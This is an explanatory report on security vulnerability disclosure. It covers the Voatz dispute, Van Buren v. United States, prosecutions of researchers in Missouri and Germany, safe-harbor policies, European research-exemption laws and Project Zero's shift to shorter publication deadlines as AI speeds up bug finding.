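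In December 2019 Voatz and Tusk Philanthropies, which had funded some of the pilot elections, hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine more than 168,000 lines of source code. The firm's *Our Full Report on the Voatz Mobile Voting Platform* (2020) confirmed the problems MIT had reported and listed 79 findings, a third of them severe. By February 26, 2020, Voatz had fixed eight of the 48 technical flaws and partly fixed six. According to VICE's *A Mobile Voting App That’s Already in Use*, Voatz had already received confirmation that MIT's report was accurate when it publicly rejected the report.

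The MIT paper therefore appeared while most of the flaws were unfixed, the situation vendors warn about. The researchers withheld their code to give Voatz time to respond. Election officials could also stop using the app without waiting for a patch, and West Virginia and a county in Washington State dropped it for the 2020 primaries. West Virginia had planned to offer the app to people with disabilities, but officials could now weigh the loss of that option against a known risk.

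### Voatz's bounty terms

Voatz said the MIT team should have used its bug bounty, a program that paid outsiders for reporting flaws. HackerOne, which runs such programs for others, hosted it. CyberScoop's *HackerOne cuts ties with mobile voting firm Voatz* reported that in February 2020 Voatz changed the terms to say it could not "guarantee safe harbor" to people who accessed its live election systems. A safe harbor is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith research. Voatz denied reducing anyone's protection and said it had only clarified the terms.

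In March HackerOne ended the program because of what it called Voatz's "pattern of interactions with the research community". HackerOne said it had never before expelled an organization in its eight years of business. Voatz disputed being kicked off, according to SearchSecurity's *Voatz disputes claims it was 'kicked off' HackerOne*. Voatz blamed a small group of researchers who believed the company had reported someone to the FBI, which it said never happened.

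The belief came from an incident in 2018. Specter and colleagues write that a University of Michigan researcher analyzed the app while it was running, that Voatz reported the incident to the authorities, and that the FBI investigated the researcher. Both accounts could be true if Voatz told election officials and the officials called the FBI.

Reporting a flaw through the approved program did not guarantee that Voatz would take it seriously either. Jack Cable, a Stanford student, reported one through HackerOne and said Voatz told him it was not critical, but the audit later rated it critical. Voatz answered that the flaw concerned a type of ballot it did not use in any current government election.

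### Van Buren and the limits of authorized access

Voatz then made its argument to the US Supreme Court in the case of Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant who had taken money to search a license-plate database. He was allowed to use the database only for police work. The CFAA punishes anyone who "exceeds authorized access" to a computer, and the Court had to decide whether this covers a person who has valid access but uses it for a forbidden purpose. If it did, it might be a federal crime to break almost any condition on the use of a computer, including a website's rule against security testing.

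Security researchers and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) filed a brief in July 2020 that cited Voatz as an example of how companies treat researchers. Voatz responded with its own brief, which its *Statement on Amicus Brief* summarizes. The company compared a computer system to a nuclear power plant that gives public tours, where a visitor who sneaks into the control room is trespassing, whatever the motive. Voatz argued that during an election its staff could not reliably tell a well-meaning intruder from an attacker, and would waste time trying. It also said researchers did not need to touch live systems because they could use bug bounties and replicas.

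An election office has good reason not to want strangers testing its servers on polling day, but the MIT team had left those servers alone, so this concern did not apply to the research that embarrassed Voatz. Voatz's argument would also let a company decide which researchers could lawfully look for its mistakes and on what terms. People who worked on election security and bug bounties said the brief "fundamentally misrepresents widely accepted practices" in their field, according to SecurityWeek.

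The Court ruled for Van Buren by six votes to three on June 3, 2021. It held that people exceed their authorized access when they are allowed to use a computer but obtain information from parts of it that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases (SCOTUSblog, *Van Buren v. United States*). They do not exceed it by looking at information they are allowed to see, even if their reason is bad. Barrett (2021), in *Van Buren v. United States*, called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". Van Buren was entitled to open the database, so he had not exceeded his authorized access.

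This ruling removed the broadest threat to researchers, but Voatz's visitor to the power plant would still be guilty, having passed through a closed gate into the control room. ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes that Barrett did not decide whether only technical barriers count as closed gates, the position the law professor Orin Kerr had urged. A sentence in a contract or policy might also be enough. EFF found it a bit odd that a footnote left this open, since most of the opinion seemed to point toward technical barriers.

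The gap matters for ordinary web testing. Suppose a customer changes a number in a web address and sees another customer's account. No password blocked this, but the company never meant to allow it. In 2011 the Australian pension fund First State Superannuation reported the researcher Patrick Webster to the police over this kind of flaw, then withdrew its legal threat after bad publicity. *Van Buren* leaves unclear whether an American in his position would have passed a gate. The ruling also did not change section 1201, state computer-crime laws or private contracts. The Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith research reduced the federal risk further, but it does not bind state prosecutors.

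### Missouri: Social Security numbers in a web page

Four months after *Van Buren*, Missouri's governor accused the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch* of hacking because its reporter Josh Renaud had read the source code of a public web page run by the state's education department. Renaud found teachers' Social Security numbers in the code. A web page's source code is the text that a site sends to every visitor's browser, and anyone can display it by pressing a key.

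The department learned of the flaw on October 12, 2021. The newspaper held the story until the state had protected the data and could check other agencies' websites for the same mistake. Renaud had done what vendors ask for under the usual standards of coordinated disclosure.

Governor Mike Parson told a news conference that someone had accessed the data of at least three educators. He said the state would investigate and that the incident might cost the state $50 million. *Research Threats* quotes the law at issue, which makes it a misdemeanor to access a computer with neither authorization nor reasonable grounds to believe one has it, and intentionally examine information about another person. The data was reportedly in base64, a standard way of writing data as text that anyone can reverse without a key. The governor's side treated decoding it as a sign of intrusion.

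Parson's best point was that somebody had looked at teachers' private information without asking them or the state. But the reporter could hardly confirm that the page contained Social Security numbers without decoding a few, and the three he decoded were close to the minimum. The state's own server had sent the numbers to his browser without restricting access.

The Cole County prosecutor declined to charge anyone, and Renaud responded publicly on February 11, 2022. By then he had spent four months as the suspect in a criminal investigation. The governor's political action committee had used the case in advertisements, and Renaud called the period one of the most difficult of his nearly 20-year career. An accusation can therefore punish someone who finds a flaw and warn others without a prosecutor having to prove a crime.

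### Modern Solution: a password in a program file

A German programmer fared worse. Modern Solution sold software that connected merchants' stock systems to online marketplaces. In 2021, while examining the software for one of the company's customers, the programmer found a password stored in a program file. The password opened a database on the company's server that held other merchants' customer data.

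He reported the problem with help from Mark Steier, who blogged about online retail. The company denied that a flaw existed but took the service offline. The finders published their report on June 23, after the service was offline, so publication did not help anyone break in through it. Modern Solution called the programmer an "ethical hacker" in its notice about the breach.

On September 15 police searched his home. He said the officers posed as parcel carriers and pushed him against a wall. They took a desktop computer, five laptops, a phone and five storage devices, all the equipment he worked with. He waited almost a year and a half to get his computer and drives back.

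German law punishes people who bypass special protection to reach data not meant for them, so the case depended partly on whether the password counted as protection. The prosecutor alleged that the programmer had decompiled the software, turning the finished program back into something like its source code. The programmer said he had opened the file in an ordinary text editor and read the password. In June 2023 a local court rejected the case because Modern Solution had failed to protect the password. The regional court in Aachen reversed that decision, and in January 2024 the local court convicted him and fined him €3,000. The Aachen court upheld the conviction in November 2024.

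The prosecution had a stronger argument than Missouri's governor did. The programmer had entered a database of strangers' personal data with a password that nobody had given him. Barrett's test might not have protected him, since a password is the clearest example of a closed gate. A careful researcher might have reported the readable password without trying it. But the company could then have said that the password opened nothing important, and it denied the flaw even after he had demonstrated it.

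Some other accusations over reported flaws have failed or been withdrawn. A court convicted Henrik Høyer after he found flaws in the computer system of his son's kindergarten, but a higher court acquitted him in March 2017 for lack of evidence. In 2021, Germany's Christian Democratic party filed a criminal complaint against Lilith Wittmann, who had exposed flaws in its campaign app, but withdrew the complaint and apologized after a public outcry. Some European countries have since moved to protect researchers who report flaws by law.

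Reporting a flaw can look like a crime to someone who doesn't know how such reports are usually made. In October 2022 four computer science students told FreeHour, a Maltese company, about flaws in its timetable app. They said they would publish the flaws after 90 days and asked whether they might qualify for a reward. Police searched three of their homes, strip-searched the students and seized their computers. FreeHour said its lawyers had advised it to report a potential threat because the email mentioned payment and set a "90 day ultimatum", and because the students had changed part of the app's display. Security companies routinely see publication deadlines and questions about bounties, but the two together could look like extortion to a small firm that had never received such an email.

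### How many researchers stay silent

These cases show that reporting a flaw can lead to an accusation of computer crime, but not how often fear of legal trouble keeps people from reporting. The most quoted figure comes from a survey by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department. Simpson (2026), in *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure*, cites the survey's finding that 60 percent of researchers said the risk of legal action might discourage them from working with a vendor.

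That describes what people might do, but in the same survey 92 percent said they had used some form of coordinated disclosure, so most of those who worried about lawsuits had worked with vendors anyway. The high figure also suggests that the survey mainly reached people who were used to reporting flaws, and missed many who had given up or never started. A researcher who is afraid to work with a vendor can also publish anonymously without telling the vendor first, so a legal threat meant to prevent full disclosure could cause it. According to the survey, though, researchers who went public had often done so because communication with the vendor had broken down.

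In a newer survey, *Under Pressure*, Doe and Whittaker (2026) asked 90 security researchers and 22 journalists about their own experiences between December 20, 2025, and January 18, 2026. Both authors report on security, one under a pseudonym. They advertised the online form on their own sites and on social media.

Among the respondents, 52 percent of the researchers and 55 percent of the journalists had received a legal threat. The report also gives an overall figure of 69 percent, which seems to be the share among the 86 people who had received any kind of threat. Most legal threats went no further than a message or a lawyer's letter. Only 8 percent of those who received legal threats, about five people, mentioned a lawsuit.

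Of the respondents who had received legal threats, 63 percent did not retract or change their work. Some of the others said their employer had made the decision because it did not want to risk a lawsuit. Of all respondents, 44 percent said fear of threats had affected their work, including some who had received no threats. One researcher who had received legal demands and a subpoena said, "I do not submit anything with my name on it now." But the 44 percent includes fear of criminals as well as companies, because the survey asked about both, and a third of the researchers had received threats from criminals.

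The announcement said the survey was about threats, which probably attracted people who had received them. Doe and Whittaker acknowledged this and were surprised that 23 percent of their respondents had never received any. In the 2017 San Diego survey, only 22 percent had received a legal threat. Threats may have become more common since then, but the gap is weak evidence of that because the two surveys recruited people so differently.

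*Research Threats*, the archive of 75 confirmed incidents, has the opposite bias. According to its introduction, *disclose.io/threats*, it includes only cases that became public in some form, and confidentiality agreements and settlements keep some researchers from telling their stories. Volunteers maintain the archive, and its coverage is uneven. It lists Missouri twice and leaves out Voatz. The second Missouri entry says the prosecutor dropped charges, although he never filed any. Several entries also insult the companies involved, so the archive is more reliable for finding cases than as a neutral account of them. It can't show how risky it is to report a flaw, because nobody counts the reports that vendors accept without trouble.

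None of these sources counts the flaws that people found but never reported. Someone who finds an exposed database and stays silent for fear of the police leaves no case to archive, and may not answer surveys for security researchers. No one can tell how many of those flaws an honest person later reported or a criminal used. If Renaud had kept quiet, Missouri might have kept sending teachers' Social Security numbers to anyone who opened the page.

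## Coordinated disclosure and safe harbors

The *Post-Dispatch* held its story until Missouri had protected the teachers' data. This followed the practice of coordinated disclosure, which researchers and vendors had worked out about twenty years earlier. The early rules mostly dealt with vendors that did nothing about reported flaws. Promises not to sue or prosecute people who report flaws came later, and their value depends heavily on who makes them.

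### Two policies from 2000

Some vendors complained that they had no chance to fix a flaw before publication, and others appealed to an unwritten standard of advance notice. In response, rain forest puppy (2000) posted *RFPolicy for vulnerability disclosure* to Bugtraq, setting out the terms he would follow and inviting others to copy them.

The second version, *Full Disclosure Policy (RFPolicy) v2.0*, gave a vendor five working days to answer the first email. The vendor then had to report progress at least every five working days, or the researcher could publish. If the vendor kept in touch and had plausible reasons for needing more time, the policy encouraged the researcher to wait. It set no limit on how long a repair could take. The researcher would help reproduce the flaw, and the vendor would credit the researcher for finding it. The policy strongly discouraged payment because people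 might mistake it for extortion.

According to Schneier, CERT/CC used to publish flaws only once a fix existed. In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) announced that from October 9 the center would publish flaws 45 days after they were reported to it, whether or not the vendor had a patch. It might publish sooner if attackers were already using a flaw, or later if the repair required a change to an established standard. Government Technology reported that the center would still not publish exploits.

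Under RFPolicy, a vendor that answers every email but fixes nothing could delay publication until the researcher loses patience, whereas CERT/CC would normally publish after 45 days. A vendor that never answers gets a week under RFPolicy. CERT/CC may publish sooner than 45 days in that case, because its *Disclosure Timing* lists silence, bad faith and denial among the reasons to publish early.

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which still sets the limit at 45 days, says that this is already hard for a large organization to meet and that a shorter limit wouldn't realistically help. The center publishes unfixed flaws after the deadline because, in its experience, people who find flaws and see no responsible route to publication often feel they have to publish on their own to force a repair. If that is right, a deadline prevents some full disclosure. The center gives no figures for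 this, but the risk of waiting 45 days is fairly small. At the rediscovery rates measured in 2017, the chance that somebody else finds a given flaw in that time is between 0.7 and 2.7 percent. Google's researchers later chose a 90-day deadline.

Rain Forest Puppy was more doubtful about partial warnings. His policy let the researcher publish everything once a vendor told the public that a flaw existed, on the theory that others would then look for it and might not follow any rules. The MIFARE case is a counterexample, since the Nijmegen team's warning gave card owners several months to add safeguards before the full paper appeared.

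### Standards, bounties and government programs

In 2014 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 29147, which describes how a vendor should receive reports of flaws and tell users about the flaws. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the vendor's internal work, such as confirming the flaw and developing a fix. Both are voluntary, and neither protects a researcher from a lawsuit.

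Companies had meanwhile started paying people who reported flaws, a practice Rain Forest Puppy had discouraged. Netscape offered a bug bounty for its browser in 1995, and by 2012 firms such as HackerOne were running bounty programs for other companies. In April and May 2016, the US Defense Department ran a bounty program called Hack the Pentagon for some of its public websites. More than 1,400 people registered, and the department accepted 138 of the flaws they reported. The program cost about $150,000, half of which went to the finders. The defense secretary, Ash Carter, estimated that an ordinary security audit would have cost more than $1 million. Participants had to register in advance, so the program didn't cover people who came across a flaw by accident. That November the department opened a permanent channel for anyone to report flaws.

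Four years later the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ordered civilian federal agencies to do the same. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) gave three reasons why people stay silent about a flaw or publish it without warning: they can't tell where to send a report, they doubt that anyone will fix the flaw, or they fear legal action. Each agency had 180 days to publish a disclosure policy covering at least one system, and two years to cover every system reachable over the internet. The policy had to accept anonymous reports and allow testing by the general public, not just by approved researchers or US citizens. It also had to promise that the agency would not pursue or recommend legal action against anyone for good-faith efforts to follow it.

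Under CISA's directive, an agency may ask a finder to keep a flaw quiet for a reasonable, limited time while it responds, but may not otherwise restrict what the finder tells others. Agencies must report to CISA how many valid flaws have stayed open for more than 90 days, so CISA can check whether they use the time to make repairs. The directive doesn't require agencies to pay finders.

Contractors also run federal systems, and the rules for them are looser. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the researcher-protection project disclose.io, reported that a defense bill passed by the House in July 2026 would direct regulators to make sure larger contractors can receive reports of flaws. The Senate's bill had no such provision.

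### A company's promise

Suppose a researcher finds a server that sends an online shop's customer records to anyone who requests them, without a password. She opens three records to see what they are, then stops. The shop has no disclosure policy. She wants to report the problem without being sued or arrested.

A company's disclosure policy may include a safe harbor for researchers. HackerOne (2022) introduced a standard text for its customers, the *Gold Standard Safe Harbor Statement*, and disclose.io offers free templates. A company that adopts HackerOne's statement agrees to treat good-faith research as authorized and waives any conflicting terms of service. It promises not to sue researchers or report them, even for bypassing technical protections. If somebody else takes legal action against them, the company will make it known that the research was done in good faith. The disclose.io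 text includes similar promises and also covers accidental violations of the policy.

Calling the research "authorized" in advance rules out a lawsuit by the company and also makes a CFAA offense harder to prove, because the law punishes access without authorization. The company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors, but they would have to show that the researcher went beyond what the company had allowed.

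However, a company can't give permission to test other people's computers, and both texts warn that the promise doesn't bind third parties. This is a serious gap because a shop's website may depend on a hosting company, a payment service and software from several other firms. To address it, GitHub shares details of a report with an affected third party only after that party has promised not to take legal action against the researcher.

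HackerOne turns the safe harbor on by default for new programs. According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, a company should not decide alone whether research was in good faith, and may not withdraw its protection afterwards. The page also describes a benefit to companies that adopt the text: if the researcher's access was authorized, it might not count as a data breach that privacy law requires them to report. That helps an honest company avoid a false alarm, but customers may still want to know that strangers could read their records.

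None of this helps the researcher in the example, because the shop has promised nothing. She could ask for a promise before giving any details, but a small firm might take the request as a threat. FreeHour reacted that way when the Maltese students mentioned a deadline and a reward.

### A prosecutor's policy

*Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, published on May 19, 2022, sets out a policy that U.S. federal prosecutors should not bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. To qualify, a person must access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and use the findings mainly to make such systems or their users safer. Looking for flaws in order to extort money does not qualify. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA, and must inform the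 deputy attorney general if they want to go ahead against its advice.

The policy also says that breaking a website's terms of service is not enough for a federal charge, a point *Van Buren* had left in some doubt. But EFF pointed out that a person may still face charges for opening files that a contract puts off limits in all circumstances, or for returning to a site after its owner has sent a letter forbidding access. EFF also worried about the word "solely", since many researchers are paid for their findings or present them at conferences.

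Federal charges against security researchers were rare before the policy. Leonard Bailey, who headed the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said the department had counted one prosecution of a researcher for security research in more than a decade. He thought researchers often confused prosecution with letters from companies threatening to sue under the CFAA. CyberScoop's *DOJ changes to CFAA guidance are overhyped, lawyers say* quotes a former prosecutor, Aaron Cooper, and an EFF lawyer, Andrew Crocker, who agreed that the policy changed little. Sujit Raman, another former Justice Department official, valued a written rule for every federal prosecutor because researchers had previously relied on informal assurances.

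Bailey's count suggests that the policy addressed the smaller part of the problem, although that depends on whom the department regards as a researcher. Companies can still sue under the CFAA, and states can still prosecute under their own laws. The department can also withdraw the policy at any time. Under a June 2026 executive order, federal prosecutors are to prioritize cases in which someone uses AI to break into a computer, according to Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management*. Researchers who use AI tools therefore have more reason to want the good-faith policy to last.

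The policy would probably cover the researcher who opened three records, if she was only looking for flaws and reports what she found, but lawyers at Jenner & Block noted that it leaves open whether viewing sensitive personal information counts as harm. Opening three records is much easier to defend than copying the whole database. If the shop orders her to stay off its server, she also takes a risk by going back to check that the flaw is fixed.

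### A copyright exemption

Section 1201 allows the Librarian of Congress to grant three-year exemptions. The first broad exemption for good-faith security research, granted in October 2015, covered consumer devices, cars, voting machines and some medical devices, but most of it did not take effect until a year later. *Posts tagged Legal*, an archive from Rapid7, a security company that lobbied for researchers, records that the Library of Congress later renewed and expanded the protection. In 2018 it dropped the list of devices, so researchers could bypass the locks on software running on any device they had lawfully acquired, or on another computer with its owner's permission. In 2021 it dropped the condition that the research break no other law, but warned that the exemption was no defense under those laws.

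The exemption lapses unless someone petitions to renew it. Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201* reports that the October 2024 rule renewed every existing exemption for which someone had filed a petition. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists security research again for the next round. On October 28, 2026, the office announced that it planned to recommend renewing all the existing exemptions except one for repairing medical devices (U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle*). If the Librarian agrees, researchers will keep the exemption until October 2030. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reports that in 2024 the office refused a separate exemption for research on AI models, which it said fell outside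 section 1201.

The exemption covers bypassing a lock, but the Librarian cannot exempt the distribution of bypassing tools. A researcher may therefore be free to find a flaw but still take a legal risk by publishing the code that demonstrates it. Verance's lawyers treated the Princeton paper itself as a banned tool, and the exemption would not have been a defense against that claim.

The exemption has also shaped criminal policy. The Justice Department took its definition of good-faith research from the Copyright Office, as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) explains. Any vagueness in that definition now affects both copyright claims and decisions about whom to prosecute.

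The exemption is irrelevant to the exposed customer records because the server had no access controls to bypass. It might have mattered if the researcher had found the server's address by breaking the encryption on the shop's app on her own phone.

### Protection by statute

Some European countries protect researchers by law. Unlike a company's promise, a statute can protect someone who finds a flaw in a system whose owner has no policy. Belgium has had such a law since February 2023, and Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Latvia published a draft for comment in July 2026.

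| | Belgium | Portugal | Latvia's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the research | No intent to defraud or harm | Only to find flaws and improve security, with no gain beyond normal professional pay | The binding text requires no particular intent |
| Limits on testing | Only what is needed to confirm the flaw | Only what is needed, with no phishing, password theft, malware or disruption | Only what is needed, with no disproportionate burden on the system and no danger to it or its data |
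| Who must hear about the flaw | The owner and the national cybersecurity center, with a first notice within 24 hours and a full report within 72 | The owner, anyone responsible for personal data involved, and the national cybersecurity center, immediately | The organization that receives the report must tell the national authority |
| Effect on criminal law | Researchers who meet the conditions are exempt from specified offenses | Researchers who meet the conditions are exempt from punishment | The draft leaves criminal law unchanged |

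In Belgium, a researcher who wants this protection may not publish the flaw without the national center's consent, so a government office can block publication but the owner can't. French law is stricter. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a 2016 law protects people who act in good faith and report a flaw only to ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. Even then the protection is limited, because the law mainly frees the agency from its duty to report the person to prosecutors and doesn't make the access lawful.

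Latvia's draft would cover providers of essential and important services and operators of critical computer systems. *Policy Pulse* objected that a careful researcher could lose protection because a fragile system crashed. The government's explanatory notes put responsibility on the researcher, who must be certain that an action is safe before taking it. This condition has a reasonable purpose, since a crash harms a hospital whatever the motive, and anyone can claim good intentions afterwards. But researchers often can't know beforehand how fragile a system is. The newsletter suggested presuming bad faith when a test does damage, while letting the researcher prove otherwise.

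The Latvian notes also say that research within the rules would not be a crime under existing law, but they don't bind a court or a prosecutor, which may matter in practice. On June 29, 2026, a month before the draft appeared, Latvian police opened a criminal case against the security expert Elvis Strazdiņš, who had publicly analyzed a breach at the state forestry company.

Germany and the United Kingdom have discussed similar changes. In 2024 the German justice ministry proposed that accessing a system should not be a crime if the person intended to find and report a flaw and needed the access to do so. A court in the Modern Solution case would then have had to decide whether the programmer needed to use the password he had found. The governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass the bill, and the next coalition promised in 2025 to give researchers legal certainty. Britain's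 Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no defense for research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and report flaws within set limits.

The researcher with the shop's records would do best in Belgium, as long as she met the deadlines and accepted the center's control over publication. In Portugal she would have to keep the data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. She might also have to show that opening the records was lawful processing of personal data, which the exemption requires. Latvia's draft would help her only if the shop were one of the regulated organizations. The United States has no comparable federal statute, so she would depend on the Justice Department choosing not to prosecute and on the shop's goodwill.

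### Confidentiality in bug bounties

A company that promises researchers legal protection may also require their silence. Kendra Albert, a lawyer who works with security researchers, argued at a 2025 USENIX conference that bug bounties had undermined the bargain behind coordinated disclosure, in which researchers delay publishing but the public eventually learns about the flaw. Some companies now accept reports only through a bounty platform and make researchers sign a confidentiality agreement first. The agreement can prohibit them from ever publishing, even if the company doesn't fix the flaw.

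Schneier, in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure*, endorsed the argument and repeated his 2007 remark that private reporting works only as long as full disclosure remains a threat. If the finder has signed away the right to publish, the vendor has no deadline. The problem is worst when a company plays down a report, as Voatz did with Jack Cable's. Under a permanent confidentiality agreement, a finder in his position could not ask outsiders to judge who was right.

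Vendors can reasonably answer that nobody has to accept a bounty, and that a company paying for research may fairly set conditions, as it would with a consultant. Bounties may also attract people who would never have examined the product for free. Publishing a flaw can hurt customers when it is hard to fix or when many of them have not installed the fix, and the company may know more about both problems than the finder does.

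This answer is convincing for a paid test of an unreleased product, or for a short delay while customers install a patch. It is much weaker when a company offers no other way to report a flaw, because the finder must then either stay silent permanently or publish without warning. It also doesn't explain why silence should continue after customers install the fix. A company could keep its bounty and still accept unpaid reports without a confidentiality agreement. CISA's directive shows that this is possible, since federal agencies may run bounties but their disclosure policies may ask for no more than a limited delay. The notes to Latvia's draft would similarly stop organizations from using program terms to narrow a researcher's legal right to disclose.

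Albert wanted platforms to ban agreements that require non-disclosure, and advised researchers that courts may not enforce every such term. A researcher who has to test a term in court faces much the same expense and uncertainty that safe harbors are supposed to remove.

### Duties to tell governments

Governments have also begun to require vendors to report flaws to them. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements sold in the EU, from phones to industrial software. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days after a fix or other remedy is available. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *From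 PHP2Shell To NISG 2026* (2026) explains that they don't have to report a flaw merely because somebody has found it. From December 2027 the Act will also require manufacturers to have a policy for coordinated disclosure, a practice the ISO standard only recommended.

The agencies can use these reports to warn organizations at risk, and the act also requires manufacturers to inform affected users. But a manufacturer will often have no patch after 24 hours. In 2023 dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that the reporting requirement would create a collection of information about unpatched flaws, which spies or criminals might steal and governments might use for surveillance.

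China's rules, in force since September 2021, are much broader. Makers of network products must report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it, even if no one has exploited it. People who find a flaw generally may not publish it before a fix exists, and they may not give unpublished details to foreigners other than the product's maker. The government can therefore learn of a flaw long before most users can protect themselves.

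The main concern is stockpiling, in which a government keeps flaws unfixed or unannounced so that its spies can exploit them. In 2023, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, that the ministry shared its reports with organizations that work with China's intelligence service. In 2022, Microsoft suggested that the rules might help explain why Chinese state hackers were using more zero-days. The timing fits that explanation, but the hackers could also have found or bought the flaws elsewhere, and nobody has shown publicly how many came from mandatory reports.

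A draft law from Germany's interior ministry, dated July 2026, would have the national cybersecurity agency pass flaws, including zero-days, to the foreign intelligence service (*Policy Pulse*). In the United States, CISA's directive bars both CISA and the agencies from submitting flaws reported under agency disclosure policies to the process in which the government decides whether to keep a flaw for its own use. Such a ban matters most where a safe harbor requires researchers to report to the state, as in Belgium and Portugal. If researchers there expected their reports to reach a spy agency, they would have to either accept that or give up their legal protection.

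## Publication deadlines: Project Zero and bugs found by AI

A safe harbor protects the person who reports a flaw, but it doesn't give the vendor a deadline for fixing it. Google's Project Zero team looks for flaws in widely used software, including other companies' products. Since 2014 it has put pressure on vendors by giving them 90 days before it publishes a flaw. In November 2026 it announced that it would cut this period to 30 days by 2028, because AI models had made it much faster to find flaws and write exploits.

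### What the 90-day deadline achieved

Before 2014, Google's researchers let vendors decide when to publish the details of a flaw. Project Zero (2019) says in an FAQ, last updated in July 2025, that they had worked this way for over a decade. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws.

From February 2015 a vendor could have up to 14 days beyond the 90-day deadline if it promised to release a fix in that time. This avoided publishing a flaw two days before a scheduled monthly patch, for example. In 2021 the team adopted a rule it called "90 + 30", under which it waited another 30 days after a fix came out so that users had time to install it.

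By July 29, 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 flaws under the 90-day deadline and published 95 of them without a patch. It counts the other 95.5 percent as fixed in time, including those fixed during a two-week grace period. Of the 1,927 flaws covered by the grace period, vendors fixed 1,629, or 84.5 percent, within 90 days. They fixed another 238 during the grace period, and Project Zero published the remaining 60 without a patch. Subtracting these figures from the totals leaves 204 earlier flaws, of which the team published 35, about 17 percent, without a patch. After the grace period was introduced, vendors missed the 90-day deadline about as often as before, but Project Zero published a much smaller share of flaws without a patch.

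This record suggests that most vendors can meet a deadline, which fits the earlier statistical finding that disclosure speeds up patches. But Project Zero gives no comparable count for the years before 2014, so its figures can't show how much of the improvement came from the deadline.

Vendors' main objection to deadlines is that publishing an unfixed flaw endangers users. Project Zero answered that its reports rarely gave attackers much help. A working attack on a modern phone or browser usually needs several flaws in a chain, and the team normally published only one. It argued that anyone skilled enough to build the rest could have found a different flaw to start from. This argument depended on exploits being hard to write.

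### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces a flaw long before publishing the details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it publishes the names of the vendor and product, the date of the report and the deadline. Willis, who announced the trial, wanted to shorten what he called the "upstream patch gap". For instance, after a chip company fixes its driver software, phone makers may take months to put the fix into their own updates. With an early notice, they know that a fix is on its way.

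Willis expected more public attention to unfixed bugs but said the notices would not help attackers, because they contained no technical details. Every complex program has flaws, so an attacker used to gain very little from learning that someone had found one in a large product. AI models have weakened this argument too, because an attacker can now have a model search the named product for the flaw.

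### "Full X"

*Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) announced the new rule, "Full X", on November 13. Project Zero now publishes a flaw X days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor has fixed it. X is 90 for now, and will fall to 60 on February 2, 2027, and to 30 on January 3, 2028. The team has dropped the grace period and the 30 days for installing fixes. The table shows when the details come out under each version of the rule.

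| Fix released | 90 + 30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 20 | Day 50 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 90 | Day 120 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |
| Day 100, with a grace period under the old rule | Day 120 at the latest | Day 90, before the fix | Day 60, before the fix | Day 30, before the fix |

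Silvanovich gave three reasons for the change. AI models have made it more likely that several people, including attackers, will find the same bug. They also help attackers work out an exploit from a patch so quickly that she thought it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume this takes no time. Finally, Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate with vendors over each one, whereas software can apply a fixed date automatically.

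Her point about patches directly challenges the 30-day wait. She argued that if attackers can learn the details from the patch, withholding them protects nobody and creates "a false sense of secrecy". Full 90 conflicts with this argument because it keeps the details of any flaw fixed before day 60 secret for longer than the old rule did. A vendor can ask for earlier publication, though, and the extra delay shrinks as X falls. From December 2026, Google's own bug bounty program will automatically publish reports that earned at least $10,000, but it will also wait until at least 30 days after the fix.

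The speed at which models can write exploits also undermines Project Zero's older claim that publishing unfixed flaws does little harm. If a model can turn a patch into an exploit almost at once, it can probably do the same with a detailed report. Silvanovich accepted that delaying publication still helps somewhat in the short term, so the team is shortening the deadline in steps.

The vendors that Project Zero consulted were mainly worried that cutting the deadline immediately would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also warned that a harsh deadline would push them to fix Project Zero's bugs ahead of more serious ones from other people, which Project Zero had already acknowledged in its FAQ that some vendors do. Finally, a vendor that can't meet a deadline may stop trying. The gradual schedule responds to the first and last concerns, but the pressure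 to put Project Zero's bugs first grows as the deadline gets shorter, unless other finders set similar deadlines.

Silvanovich refused to vary the deadline by severity, arguing that a flaw's severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find it. That is true if attackers search at random, but users also care about how much damage a flaw could do. A policy that considers both likelihood and damage would give vendors less time to fix the worst flaws, as Anthropic has chosen to do.

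### Exceptions for hardware

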